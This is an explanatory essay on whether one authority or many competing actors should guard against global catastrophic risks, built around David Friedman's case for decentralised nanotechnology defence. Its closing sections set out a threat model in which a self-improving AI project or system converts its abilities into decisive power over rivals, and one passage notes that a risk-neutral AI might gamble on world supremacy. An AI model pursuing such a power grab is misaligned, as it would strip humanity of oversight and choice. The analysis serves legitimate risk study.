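# Competing Solutions to Global Catastrophic Risk and the Problem of a Decisive First Lead

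## The question and the ideas it rests on

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could seriously harm people across the world or even cause human extinction. Examples include nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts, and new technologies may add others. People who study these risks disagree about who should protect against them. A centralised solution relies on one authority to control the dangerous technology. Under a decentralised solution, many independent actors are free to try their own defences. The economist David Friedman has argued for this approach. The main objection is that the first actor to master a powerful enough technology could end the competition between them.

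Suppose ten groups are preparing for machines the size of bacteria that can build copies of themselves from ordinary matter. One group is working on a counter-machine that hunts the copies, another on sensors, a third on sealed shelters, and the other seven on other approaches. Nobody knows which of these will work. Then one group builds a working machine a week before anybody else.

On one view, a one-week lead hardly matters, because the other nine groups will soon have the technology too, and the world will have nine more defences if the first group's turns out to be bad. On the other view, the lead may be decisive. If the machines can help to design better machines, the first group could use the week to pull further ahead and then stop the other nine from ever finishing, which would leave the world with only one defence, owned by one group.

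### The terms of the dispute

Nobody has drawn an exact line between a large disaster and a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, put it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) reported in a review of the book. The definition in the U.S. Code has no figures and covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The most extreme are existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) as those that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. Competition normally works by trial and error, with some people failing and others copying those who did not. Bostrom objects that nobody learns from an extinction, so people have to compare defences against one beforehand.

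A decisive lead, which Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", is an advantage large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals combined. If the group with the early machine could defeat any one of the other nine but would lose to a coalition of them, its lead is not decisive. The size of the advantage needed also depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

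Such a lead might produce a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of world affairs that no rival can challenge. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that its powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also allowed for a moral code that enforces itself, if everyone found it in their interest to comply. States could in principle agree to form a singleton, so it need not come from a technological race.

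Recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to a system raises its ability to make the next, could turn a short lead into a decisive one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, proposing that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the loop can run through AI systems, human researchers, automated tests and computing equipment together, although readers often picture a lone program rewriting its own code.

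Not every useful research tool starts such a loop, because each discovery tends to be harder than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where a gain in AI research ability raises future research productivity enough to outweigh that growing difficulty. In an invented example, a system doubles its research ability in 100 days. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before (80 days, then 64), the system's ability would in theory exceed any finite level within 500 days. If each takes 20% more time (120 days, then 144), progress continues but keeps slowing down.

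The accelerating case resembles hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. No physical system can sustain this to infinity. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to eventually bend the curve into an S shape, but say nobody yet knows where that will happen for AI research. The dispute over first leads depends less on the infinite limit than on how far the leader gets before the curve bends.

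Spillover, the flow of a leader's advances to rivals through sale, publication, imitation, staff moves or theft, shrinks the lead. If an engineer leaves the first group on the third day and takes working plans to a rival, the rival is three days behind instead of seven. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) summarises and disputes the view, which Kokotajlo had often heard, that AI will grow continuously across many projects, trade and theft will spread the advances, and coalitions will balance whoever is in front. Spillover keeps nine rivals in the race, but it also gives each of them the dangerous machine.

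How bad that is depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of doing harm with a technology relative to the cost of preventing that harm. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, quote a simple version from the security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones, in which the balance is 3:1 if a state must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, also treat it as a ratio of costs.

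Garfinkel and Dafoe think a single ratio is too simple, because the balance can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, while a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. They replace the single ratio with a function that divides each amount *D* the defender spends by *A*, the smallest amount that gives the attacker a chosen level of expected success. A higher result means an easier attack. In their models of ground invasion and of the hunt for unknown software flaws, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at low levels of spending and the defender at high ones.

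The same tool can also help both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a program that finds software flaws, which can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Being ahead does not guarantee protection either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a very good protein-prediction model may still fail to find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one.

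### Why anyone wants several solutions

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not in the long run, and sees advantages in a good one, such as an end to arms races. But *What is a Singleton?* also gives an argument against one. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it, some of its people can leave, technology arrives from abroad, and the example of better-run neighbours encourages reform or revolution. If a singleton goes bad, none of these corrections is available. The argument applies both to honest mistakes, which people can recognise by comparing their state with others, and to abuse, which is harder when victims have somewhere to go and outsiders have the means to intervene.

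Having several solutions also makes their errors less likely to coincide. If three defences each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they share one flaw and always fail together, the chance is 20%, the same as with a single defence.

The true figure usually lies between these two, and often closer to the worse one than people expect. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw common to all three defences, and that their remaining failures are independent, so that each still fails 20% of the time overall. All three then fail together about 5.4% of the time. Adding more defences with the same flaw cannot bring the total below 5%. The DC-10 airliner, for example, had three sets of hydraulic lines, but a single accident could destroy them all because they ran through the same part of the aircraft. Paté-Cornell, Dillon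 and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, observe that a component and its backup are rarely truly independent, although the backup generally still helps somewhat.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied the same arithmetic to methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Ten independent methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail 10% of the time, ten times as often as a single method with a 1% failure rate. Dung and Mai then compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The methods that take few resources to adopt shared almost all of their weaknesses, largely because they rely on the same way of training models. Methods with different weaknesses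 tended to require more resources. The comparison rests on the two researchers' judgements about a sample of methods, and they call it exploratory. Still, it suggests that ten separately owned companies could provide far fewer than ten independent defences if they all use the same low-resource techniques.

Extra defences can do harm. Scott Sagan's *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that more guards at nuclear sites might reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the three mechanisms Sagan proposed: an error that affects every guard at once, shirking by guards who rely on the others, and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel safe. A computer simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three.

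### When one success is enough, and when one failure is

The arithmetic so far assumes that one working defence is enough, which is fair for deflecting an asteroid. If ten countries each build an interceptor and only one hits, everybody is still saved. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (Hirshleifer 1983, in *From weakest-link to best-shot*) called this the best-shot rule, since the whole community gets the benefit of the most successful individual effort. He showed that voluntary contributors, who already supply too little of most public goods, do even worse under this rule, and in the asteroid example each country has a reason to leave the interceptor to another.

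Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, by contrast, the community gets only as much protection as its least careful member provides. Engineered viruses and the self-copying machines may both work this way. If any one of ten independent actors can cause the catastrophe, and each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that none of them does is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the total risk is about 18%. With fifty actors it is about 64%. To get the total for ten actors down to 1%, each would have to cut its own risk about twentyfold, to 0.1%.

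Independence is valuable among defences, but among actors who could each cause a catastrophe it raises the total risk. If the ten actors were perfectly correlated, so that either all of them caused a catastrophe or none did, the total risk would be 2% instead of 18%.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* applied the weakest-link rule to destructive machines that replicate in the wild. Because a single breach could be terminal, it argued that responsible states should keep the technology from spreading until a reliable defence exists, by force if persuasion fails. Alexey Turchin (Turchin 2018, in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*) was more sympathetic to decentralised monitoring, in which citizens and networks watch for danger, because governments adapt too slowly to new risks. But Turchin conceded that such a system is weak against anyone determined to work in secret, and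 under the weakest-link rule one such person could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Both rules apply to most real dangers, because many people could do harm and several defences stand in their way. If we combine the two examples, ten actors give an 18% chance of at least one attack. Assuming that each defence stops either every attack or none, three independent defences would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.15%. Three defences that share one flaw would reduce it only to about 3.7%, which is worse than the 2% risk from a single actor whom nobody can stop. The numbers are invented, but they show that whether it is safer for many actors or one to have a technology depends on whether defences against it are feasible and whether they fail separately. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar distinction, recommending wide access to technologies that favour defence but not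 to those that favour catastrophic attack.

### Three questions inside one

The claim that the first group "wins" contains three separate claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the next.

Whether any one actor gets a decisive lead depends mostly on speed and on whether recursive self-improvement advances the leader faster than spillover helps rivals catch up, and hardly at all on the leader's character.

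Whether anyone will gain such a lead is a separate question from whether they would use it. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) asks first whether a global hegemon will emerge, and then whether it will be malevolent or benevolent. The standard example is the United States in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Readers argued over this example in the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One thought the bomb might have been enough for world domination if the Americans had struck without moral restraint. Another doubted that losing a few cities would have broken the Soviet Union, which had recovered from the German invasion. A third replied that a government facing even odds of supremacy and destruction would probably decline the gamble, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. Uncertainty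 about the size of a lead therefore restrains its holder, but only if the holder fears losing. A holder could also use its lead narrowly. Bostrom describes a leader that keeps others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its own security, which would leave much of life unaffected.

According to Bostrom, a world with one winner could still be diverse. A singleton "need not be monolithic", and might contain a great variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies as insurance against its own mistakes. Those societies could try different things and learn from each other, which is part of what people want from having several solutions. But full pluralism requires several independent solutions, none of which can shut down the rest. Variety inside a singleton lasts only as long as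 the singleton permits it, so it gives little protection against a bad singleton. People also could not count on correcting the choice later. Turchin warns that they could make a world-governing AI only once, because a hostile one would prevent any other from appearing.

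## David Friedman's case for decentralised solutions

David Friedman is an economist with a doctorate in physics who taught law at Santa Clara University. His book *Future Imperfect* (Friedman, 2002) grew out of a seminar there that took up a new technology each week and worked out how it would affect the law. The book singles out three technologies that could wipe out the human species or change it radically within most readers' lifetimes: nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and full virtual reality. Friedman makes the case for decentralised solutions in the chapter on nanotechnology, which here means building machines whose parts are single atoms.

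The draft is dated 13 April 2002, and Friedman was still inviting comments on the manuscript two years later, as Marginal Revolution's *Future Imperfect* (2004) noted. Cambridge University Press published the finished book in July 2008, with the nanotechnology chapter titled *Very Small Legos*. Friedman changed some of the text in between. On the draft's first page, an imaginary official of a century ago worries that horses will starve for lack of hay. In the version that the political scientist Kenneth Oye quoted in a review, *Embracing uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2009), the official worries about streets clogged with manure. The argument and quotations below follow the 2002 draft.

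### Precautions that need a single careful owner

An assembler is a molecular machine that can build many kinds of molecular machine, including more assemblers. A replicator is simpler and builds only copies of itself. If a replicator ran on sunlight and common materials, it and its copies could soon turn everything from the soil upwards into replicators. Writers on nanotechnology call this "grey goo". Friedman quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" might reduce the living world to dust within days.

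Friedman thinks a careful developer could avoid this by building assemblers but no other self-copying machines, and keeping them in sealed containers. The developer could also make them depend on a material that does not occur in nature, and fit a counter that stops the copying after a set number of generations. A cosmic ray might still damage a machine's instructions and disable the counter, and the machine's descendants could then evolve as wild bacteria do. So Friedman suggests giving each machine three copies of its instructions and having it act only when all three agree. If a particular fault has one chance in a million of appearing in one copy, and faults are independent, it has one chance in 10¹⁸ of appearing in all three. Among a trillion machines, the chance that any has the fault in all three copies is about one in a million.

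These precautions protect people only from the developer who takes them. Another developer may leave out the counter to save time, or may want a weapon. Friedman therefore says the precautions could work if only one organisation had the technology and it was prudent and benevolent. A treaty could in principle impose the same precautions on fifty developers, but somebody would still have to find and stop a fifty-first who had not signed.

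### The week in which one organisation wins

Friedman says a monopoly on nanotechnology looks extremely unlikely, but describes how one might come about. In his scenario, several organisations, probably governments, accept that nanotechnology is possible well before anybody can build an assembler. Each uses computers to design what it will build once it has an assembler, including engineered plagues, drugs that make people obedient and superweapons. Then one organisation gets a working assembler, which copies itself, as do its copies. After forty doublings, the organisation has about 1.1 trillion assemblers and sets them to work on the stored designs. Within a week it governs the world, and it promptly bans all rival research in nanotechnology.

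Friedman does not say how long a doubling takes. At one hour each, forty doublings would take less than two days, and at four hours each they would take most of a week. The organisation finished the difficult design work in advance, so the assemblers need not become any cleverer in that time. It only needs to manufacture its designs, and its factories multiply by themselves. Its rivals also have designs and lack only an assembler, so the winner has to act before a rival builds one, perhaps days or hours later.

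Friedman calls this "a wildly implausible scenario" but is not sure that it is impossible, and does not entirely trust his own intuition about such a powerful technology. He is more definite that the winner would be a world government with almost unlimited power, and he sees no reason to expect it to behave better than past governments that had such power. In a later chapter on space travel, he lists "global government" alongside grey goo among the catastrophes that might make people want somewhere else to live.

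Such a government might also last a long time. In a later talk, Serious Science's *Freedom and Technology*, Friedman said that Francisco Franco would still be ruling Spain if somebody had solved ageing fifty years earlier. Friedman expects that nanotechnology could produce machines that repair the body cell by cell, so the organisation that took over the world in a week might also be able to keep its leader alive.

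Friedman's case for decentralisation starts only after this, with the words "Suppose we avoid world dictatorship". He does not explain how the world would avoid it, or why the first organisation would fail, hesitate or lose its lead. The rest of the chapter concerns a world with several governments, some of them reasonably free, in which knowledge of nanotechnology is fairly widespread. He therefore sets aside the problem of a decisive lead, and his argument applies only to futures without a one-week victory. Those are 95% of possible futures if the chance of such a victory is 5%, but only 40% if the chance is 60%.

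Even people who hoped for widespread access doubted they would get it. *Nanotechnology is decentralized control feasible*, published by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, describes a world with such access as a chance to deal with poverty and hunger, but calls it the least likely of four possible outcomes.

Setting the problem aside also affects what people should do now. Someone who thinks one organisation will probably win might rather help the most trustworthy candidate, such as an alliance of democracies, than encourage many competitors. Friedman's view of past governments is a reason to doubt that any candidate would stay trustworthy. A world government, with no neighbours to correct it, might behave even worse than those governments.

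### The fox and the hen house

In a world with several governments, each could keep a dangerous technology as a monopoly and let the public buy only the products. Drexler proposed a more liberal version in which anybody could experiment, but only inside a sealed laboratory that nobody could open, and governments would strictly control the use of the resulting designs. Friedman points out that once the basic knowledge is public, a government could enforce these restrictions only by keeping its own lead in nanotechnology, and that lead would give it extraordinary tools for watching people.

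Friedman's main complaint is that a government monopoly means "setting the fox to guard the hen house". Governments do most of the research into how to kill large numbers of people, for military purposes, though private individuals occasionally do some. A government might build grey goo to threaten everyone else with universal suicide. More probably, it would design machines to kill selected people or destroy another country's property, and these might prove more destructive than it intended. Military secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, because outsiders cannot point out a risk they do not know about. Friedman gives the example of an accident at a Soviet germ-warfare plant that killed people in a nearby city.

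This is a strong argument against leaving the technology to competing governments, but a weaker one against a single world authority. Governments develop weapons largely because they have foreign rivals, and a world government would have none, although it might still want machines to control its own subjects. Friedman has to rely on his more general fear of unlimited power to argue against a world government.

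A world of several governments may also be unstable. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, expects it to be more dangerous than the nuclear balance of the Cold War. Nuclear weapons require large industrial programmes that other countries can track. With molecular manufacturing, a state could test new weapons quickly and then produce huge numbers overnight, so its neighbours could hardly know how strong it was. More states might also have the technology. A government that cannot tell whether it is falling behind has a reason to strike early. If this is right, a world that escaped dictatorship in the first week could still face war or a later takeover.

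Friedman's argument about foxes adds to this worry, because the governments in that arms race are the ones whose military research he fears. He argues that giving each government a monopoly at home would not end the race, but he does not say what would.

### Expensive and cheap nanotechnology

Friedman argues that the harm done by a government monopoly depends on the price of the technology. If designing a useful molecular machine takes billions of dollars in equipment and skilled labour, probably only a government would make grey goo on purpose, and any organisation large enough to make it by accident would probably be organised well enough to take precautions. Companies would invest heavily in defences, because they would sell well. In that case, a government monopoly would leave the main source of danger in place and could shut down much of the work on protection.

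If nanotechnology becomes cheap, perhaps a few decades later, and anyone can design grey goo on a desktop, Friedman expects dangerous machines to appear for the same reasons as computer viruses. Some would come from clever people who meant no harm but made a mistake, as with the original Internet worm. Others would come from people who caused more mischief than they intended, or from the few who wanted to bring about the apocalypse. Friedman thinks hardly anything could keep cheap nanotechnology from those who wanted it, except perhaps a small number of dictatorships with a lead over both their rivals and their subjects, and he doubts even they could.

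A monopoly therefore does little good while nanotechnology is expensive and is nearly impossible to enforce once it is cheap. Drexler's sealed laboratories avoid part of the first problem, since companies could keep designing defences inside them. Friedman also leaves out what a temporary monopoly might achieve while prices were falling. If controls delayed the first desktop replicator by ten years, defenders would have ten more years to prepare. The extra time would help even if the controls eventually failed, provided the defenders had access to the technology in the meantime.

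### Who pays for protection

Friedman expects far more resources to go into protection against cheap attacks than private attackers spend on doing harm, as is already the case, because people "want to live and will pay for the privilege". Machines that patrol the body and repair its cells might deal with engineered plagues. Unless attack has an overwhelming advantage over defence, he thinks such protection should almost entirely remove the threat from terrorists in basements and careless experimenters. The serious danger would then come from organisations, nearly all of them governments, that can spend billions of dollars on molecular weapons.

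Whether defenders win depends on what it costs to stop each attack, as well as on how much each side spends. Suppose people spend $500 billion a year on protection and private attackers spend $5 million, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. The defenders win if cancelling each dollar of attack costs them less than $100,000. Replicators can push the cost above that limit because the attacker pays only for the first machine, which then makes the rest. If a design costs $50,000 and stopping it costs $10 billion, the defenders need a ratio of 200,000 to 1 and cannot afford to stop every such design.

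Economists would also object that protection against a global danger is largely a public good, because a supplier cannot provide it to one person without providing it to everyone else. Suppose a fleet of machines that hunts replicators in the open air costs $20 billion and would be worth $10 to each of 8 billion people. The total benefit is $80 billion, so the fleet is well worth building. But nobody has much reason to contribute $10, since one contribution will not decide whether the fleet exists and people who pay nothing get the same protection. A company that built the fleet could not make non-contributors pay for it.

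Some defences do not have this problem. People who want a machine that repairs their own cells have to buy it, so Friedman's claim about willingness to pay is most convincing for products like this. Such machines would help against a plague, but would not save their owners from starving if replicators had eaten every crop.

Friedman had already addressed this problem in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), his case for a society without government, where he called national defence "the hard problem" because it is a public good. He conceded that he would keep a government to provide it if he could find no other way to hold off foreign governments. Yet in the nanotechnology chapter he does not consider whether defence against replicators is hard in the same way. Discussing private ways of dealing with computer crime and copying, Oye made the related but broader criticism that Friedman did not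 set out the conditions under which voluntary collective action works.

One reply is that charities sometimes pay for public goods. According to an article from the Manhattan Institute, the March of Dimes, a private charity, funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine and oversaw its first large trials. Another reply is that governments can pay without a world authority forcing them to. In the example of the $20 billion fleet, a country that received 30% of the benefit would gain $24 billion and could sensibly build the whole fleet alone, though a country that received 4% would gain only $3.2 billion and could not.

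The public-good objection is strong against a decentralised solution that relies entirely on private customers. It is weaker against one that includes many governments, as long as one is large enough or enough of them cooperate. But Friedman distrusts governments as developers of this technology, and the more of the defence they have to finance, the more he has to rely on them.

### What living things show about attack and defence

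Friedman's case assumes that attack is not far easier than defence, an assumption he calls crucial. Grey goo might seem to refute it, because a machine that has to recognise and stop the goo is likely to be more elaborate than one that only needs to copy itself.

Friedman replies that "the experiment has been done". Living things are also molecular machines, and natural selection has shaped all of them, from viruses to blue whales, to turn as much of their surroundings as they can into copies of themselves. After billions of years, the simple ones have not gained an overwhelming advantage, since blue whales and human beings are still around.

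Friedman concedes the main weakness of the comparison, which is that engineers will be able to build things evolution could not, and some of them may be far better replicators than any microbe. In a passage included in the draft's notes, Drexler explains why evolution has left so much unexplored. The cell's machinery is specialised for making proteins, and life cannot shut down while replacing it with something better, as a factory can. Evolution may therefore never have produced the most dangerous designs.

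The survival of a species is also a low standard. Smallpox did not exterminate humanity, but Friedman puts its death rate in an unvaccinated population at up to 30%. If a replicator killed that share of people worldwide, human beings would "still be around" after more than two billion deaths. Human survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because if simple replicators had destroyed all complex life on a planet, nobody there would be left to record it.

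Natural microbes also face a limit that designed ones might not. A germ that kills its hosts too fast often has less chance to spread, so natural selection can favour milder strains. But someone who wants to kill everybody can design a germ that spreads for weeks before it makes anyone ill.

The comparison with biology gives some support to decentralised defence. Each animal has its own immune system, and individuals differ in their genes, so a disease that kills one often leaves another alive. No central authority directs this protection, and it improves as it meets new threats. Engineers could presumably build defences that learn much faster than animals evolve. The evidence from biology therefore counts against the idea that simple attackers must always win, though it cannot show how often they would win against defences that nobody has built yet.

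### Cheap destruction and central control

Friedman generally prefers decentralised solutions, but he admits that the case for central regulation looks much stronger than usual if a talented teenager could end the world from a basement. He notes that this case persuaded Drexler and others who normally favoured markets to treat nanotechnology as a partial exception.

Bostrom developed that case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines, for example, that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have controlled those materials as they control enriched uranium,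 and a few people in any large population would have set off such explosions.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing things that almost everybody condemns, there is no effective global governance to solve serious cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, stabilising the world might require very effective preventive policing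 and stronger global governance. As an example of such policing, he describes a system in which everybody wears a device that records them continuously.

A rough calculation shows why technology that makes mass destruction easy is so hard to deal with. Suppose one person in 100 million would try to release a catastrophic replicator each year. In a population of 8 billion, that is 80 attempts a year. If the attempts are independent and one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, keeping the yearly risk below 1% requires each attempt to have no more than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of success. Even at a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would be about 63%.

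Friedman's best reply is that the attempts may not be independent. If a machine can recognise and destroy a whole class of replicators, it may stop all 80 attempts as easily as one. The number of attackers then matters much less than whether the defence works against that class. Several teams working on different defences are more likely to find one that does. But the 80 attackers may try 80 different designs, and the defence would have to stop every one.

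Friedman and Bostrom agree about much of the problem. Both think that only extraordinary surveillance could keep a cheap and widely wanted technology under control, and both recognise that a government with such powers could become a tyranny. They differ over how the risks compare. Give free survival a value of 1, extinction 0 and life under a world tyranny *v*. Let *c* be the chance that decentralisation ends in extinction, and *g* the chance that a world authority governs well, in which case the outcome is also worth 1. Assume for simplicity that the authority would certainly prevent extinction. Decentralisation is then worth 1 − *c* on average, and the authority *g* + (1 − *g*)*v*. The authority is the better choice when

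*c* > (1 − *g*)(1 − *v*).

Friedman says that a world government of the kind in the assembler story would be an improvement on grey goo, "but not much", so let *v* be 0.1. He sees no reason to expect it to behave well, so let *g* be 0. Decentralisation is then the better choice unless it has more than a 90% chance of ending in extinction. With *v* and *g* both at 0.5, the authority is better once the risk exceeds 25%. Two people who agree completely about nanotechnology could therefore still disagree about who should control it, if one has more faith in governments.

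### Smallpox as a failure of central control

Friedman's historical evidence comes from the autumn of 2001, when he began reading about smallpox shortly after the 11 September attacks. For the only time in his life, he thought there was a significant chance that many of the people close to him would die. Public health authorities had eliminated the disease and then stopped vaccinating people. The United States had kept enough vaccine for only a small part of its population, and as far as he could tell no other country had large supplies. A terrorist might have stolen the virus from a government laboratory, or perhaps recovered it from bodies buried in the Arctic. Friedman estimated that an attack could have killed hundreds of millions of people, possibly more than a billion.

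Friedman blames central control. He argues that governments ran the field under one policy, and "the center had decided that the problem was solved". Other experts also took the danger of smallpox seriously, and the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) reported concern that samples of the virus might have fallen into the wrong hands.

One objection is that a coordinated world campaign eradicated smallpox in the first place. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 to the World Health Organization, which declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In their foreword to a book by the epidemiologist William Foege, who took part in the campaign, Odom and Milbank credit its success to a shared global objective, a clear plan suited to the disease and cooperation at every level from villages to international bodies. The weakest-link rule applied, since a single country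 that let smallpox continue could have reinfected the others. If private customers had bought vaccine only for themselves, it would probably not have reached every village.

Friedman's defenders can point to how the smallpox eradication campaign operated. D. A. Henderson, who directed it for the World Health Organization, distrusted detailed planning from above. Econlib's *Henderson on Pandemic Planning* attributes much of the team's success to his understanding that people with direct local experience should manage events. The campaign pursued a global aim through many local methods. It also did not need a world government, as the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War. Eradication is therefore good evidence for coordination, but not for giving a single authority control of a technology.

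It is also doubtful that a free market would have kept the vaccine ready. Few people would have paid for vaccination against a disease that no longer existed, especially since the old vaccine sometimes had serious side effects, and a manufacturer without customers would have closed the production line. A reserve for an unlikely emergency has the same public-good problem as the fleet of hunting machines. An insurer, hospital or cautious billionaire might have paid for one, and Friedman values that sort of variety, but he does not show that anyone would have.

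No single centre controlled the world's vaccine in 2001. Well over a hundred national governments could each have kept a large supply, but on Friedman's own account hardly any did, because they had all drawn the same conclusion from the same success. Their shared mistake shows that having many decision-makers does not protect anybody if they all follow the same advice.

The shortage ended within about two years of the attacks, when the United States had obtained enough vaccine for its entire population, although some doctors still thought the country was badly prepared to contain an outbreak quickly. The government had noticed and corrected its error, which counts against the idea that central authorities cannot learn. But it did so only after a scare, and the correction would have come too late if an attack with the disease had come first.

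Oye suggests a remedy that does not require decentralisation. He argues that policymakers never have all the information they need, so they should treat policies as experiments and include provisions for revising them. He cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which requires its members to gather information that may help to revise its targets. A smallpox programme designed this way might have reviewed its vaccine reserves every few years. This approach works for policies that fail gradually or give some warning, but a replicator that destroys the soil in a few days would leave no time to revise the policy.

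### Artificial intelligence and Friedman's later remarks

Friedman applies almost none of this reasoning to intelligent machines in his chapter on AI, published as *Dangerous Company* (2008). In the 2002 draft, he uses the inventor Raymond Kurzweil's estimate that computers will reach human-level intelligence in about thirty years, and assumes that their power will keep doubling every year or two. Ten years later they would be 32 to 1,024 times as powerful, and Friedman settles on "something like a hundred times as smart as we are". People would then be in the position of chimpanzees, and "had better hope that our new masters like us".

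Friedman's remedy, also from Kurzweil, is for people to move part of their thinking into computers so that they improve at the same rate. This is a decentralised solution of a sort, since each person would keep up individually. The chapter does not cover what would happen if a few people or one company did this years before everyone else, who builds the first human-level machine, or whether that machine might help its owner build the next one sooner. Friedman treats the smarter machines as a new population that arrives everywhere at about the same time, so the problem of a decisive lead does not arise.

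The assumption that intelligence keeps pace with computing power is also weak. More powerful hardware does not automatically make a program more intelligent, as Friedman accepts when he says that somebody still has to find a way to produce the software. He also allows that growth in computing power might reach a natural limit, or that the human mind might not be software at all.

When the book came out in 2008, Friedman spoke about it at Google and to the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Cambridge University Press' *David Friedman in the SF Chronicle* (2008) reproduced part of the newspaper's report, in which he compared technology to a train and said, "There are no brakes available." He thought that whatever can be done will be done, so the interesting question is how to adapt. The Cato Institute quoted him as saying that he worried much more about a harmful government response than about the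 government failing to protect him. He added that it was a mistake to think of the world as if somebody were in charge, because nobody ever had been.

These remarks fit badly with the story of the first assembler, in which somebody does take charge of the world and immediately forbids all further research. Nobody has been in charge so far, which is some evidence that taking charge is hard, but Friedman chose these technologies because they might make possible things that have never happened.

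In the later talk for Serious Science, Friedman again listed nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI as three ways to kill off the human race. This time he imagined "some crazy kid in his basement" who makes a disease that kills everyone. He also replaced the chimpanzees with gerbils, whose best hope is that their owners like pets. He did not repeat the claim that spending on protection would defeat the private attacker.

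In a Substack essay, *Thoughts on AI Catastrophe*, Friedman observed that a program that learns from human writing has a huge amount of material on what people say, but nothing comparable on what people do when they want to take over the world. One reader replied that the program does have fiction's would-be conquerors to learn from, though their plans would probably fail. Friedman's point is a reason to doubt that a program could learn to seize power by imitating people. It is less reassuring about systems that also learn by trial and error, or about a human owner who wants power and uses the program to get it.

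Friedman's AI chapter has no counterpart to his nanotechnology argument, which involves competing defences and paying customers. Other writers have since tried to supply one. One such attempt, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2018), treats trustworthy computer security as necessary for any decentralised approach to work.

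## The argument that the first mover ends the competition

Friedman's case for decentralised solutions starts from a world that has already avoided dictatorship by whoever gets the technology first. Other writers think avoiding it is the hard part. They argue that once a technology can speed up its own development, the first project to master it will be able to stop all the others. The argument has five premises:

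1. Some project builds a system, most likely an AI, that can improve itself.
2. Each improvement makes the next one easier, so the system's abilities rise very fast.
3. The gains stay with the project that made them.
4. The project, or the system itself, can turn those abilities into power over its rivals.
5. It uses that power before any rival catches up.

If all five are true, only the first solution counts. The merits of the others do not matter, because nobody gets to try them.

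Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance. That is high enough to undermine a plan that works only if the argument is wrong.

The conclusion also changes the value of having many competitors. Suppose ten projects are equally likely to finish first, and three of them have a safe design. Under Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, the three safe designs would be enough, while under the weakest-link rule, the seven unsafe ones could be fatal. If the first project to finish ends the competition, the chance of a good outcome is 30%, and adding ten more projects with the same mix would not change it. If safe designs take longer to build, the chance is lower still.

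### From Good's last invention to Bostrom's frontrunner

I. J. Good's 1965 paper on machines that design better machines supplied the first two premises. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" once somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky opened his report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paper. Good was comparing machines with humanity, however, and the argument about rival projects came later.

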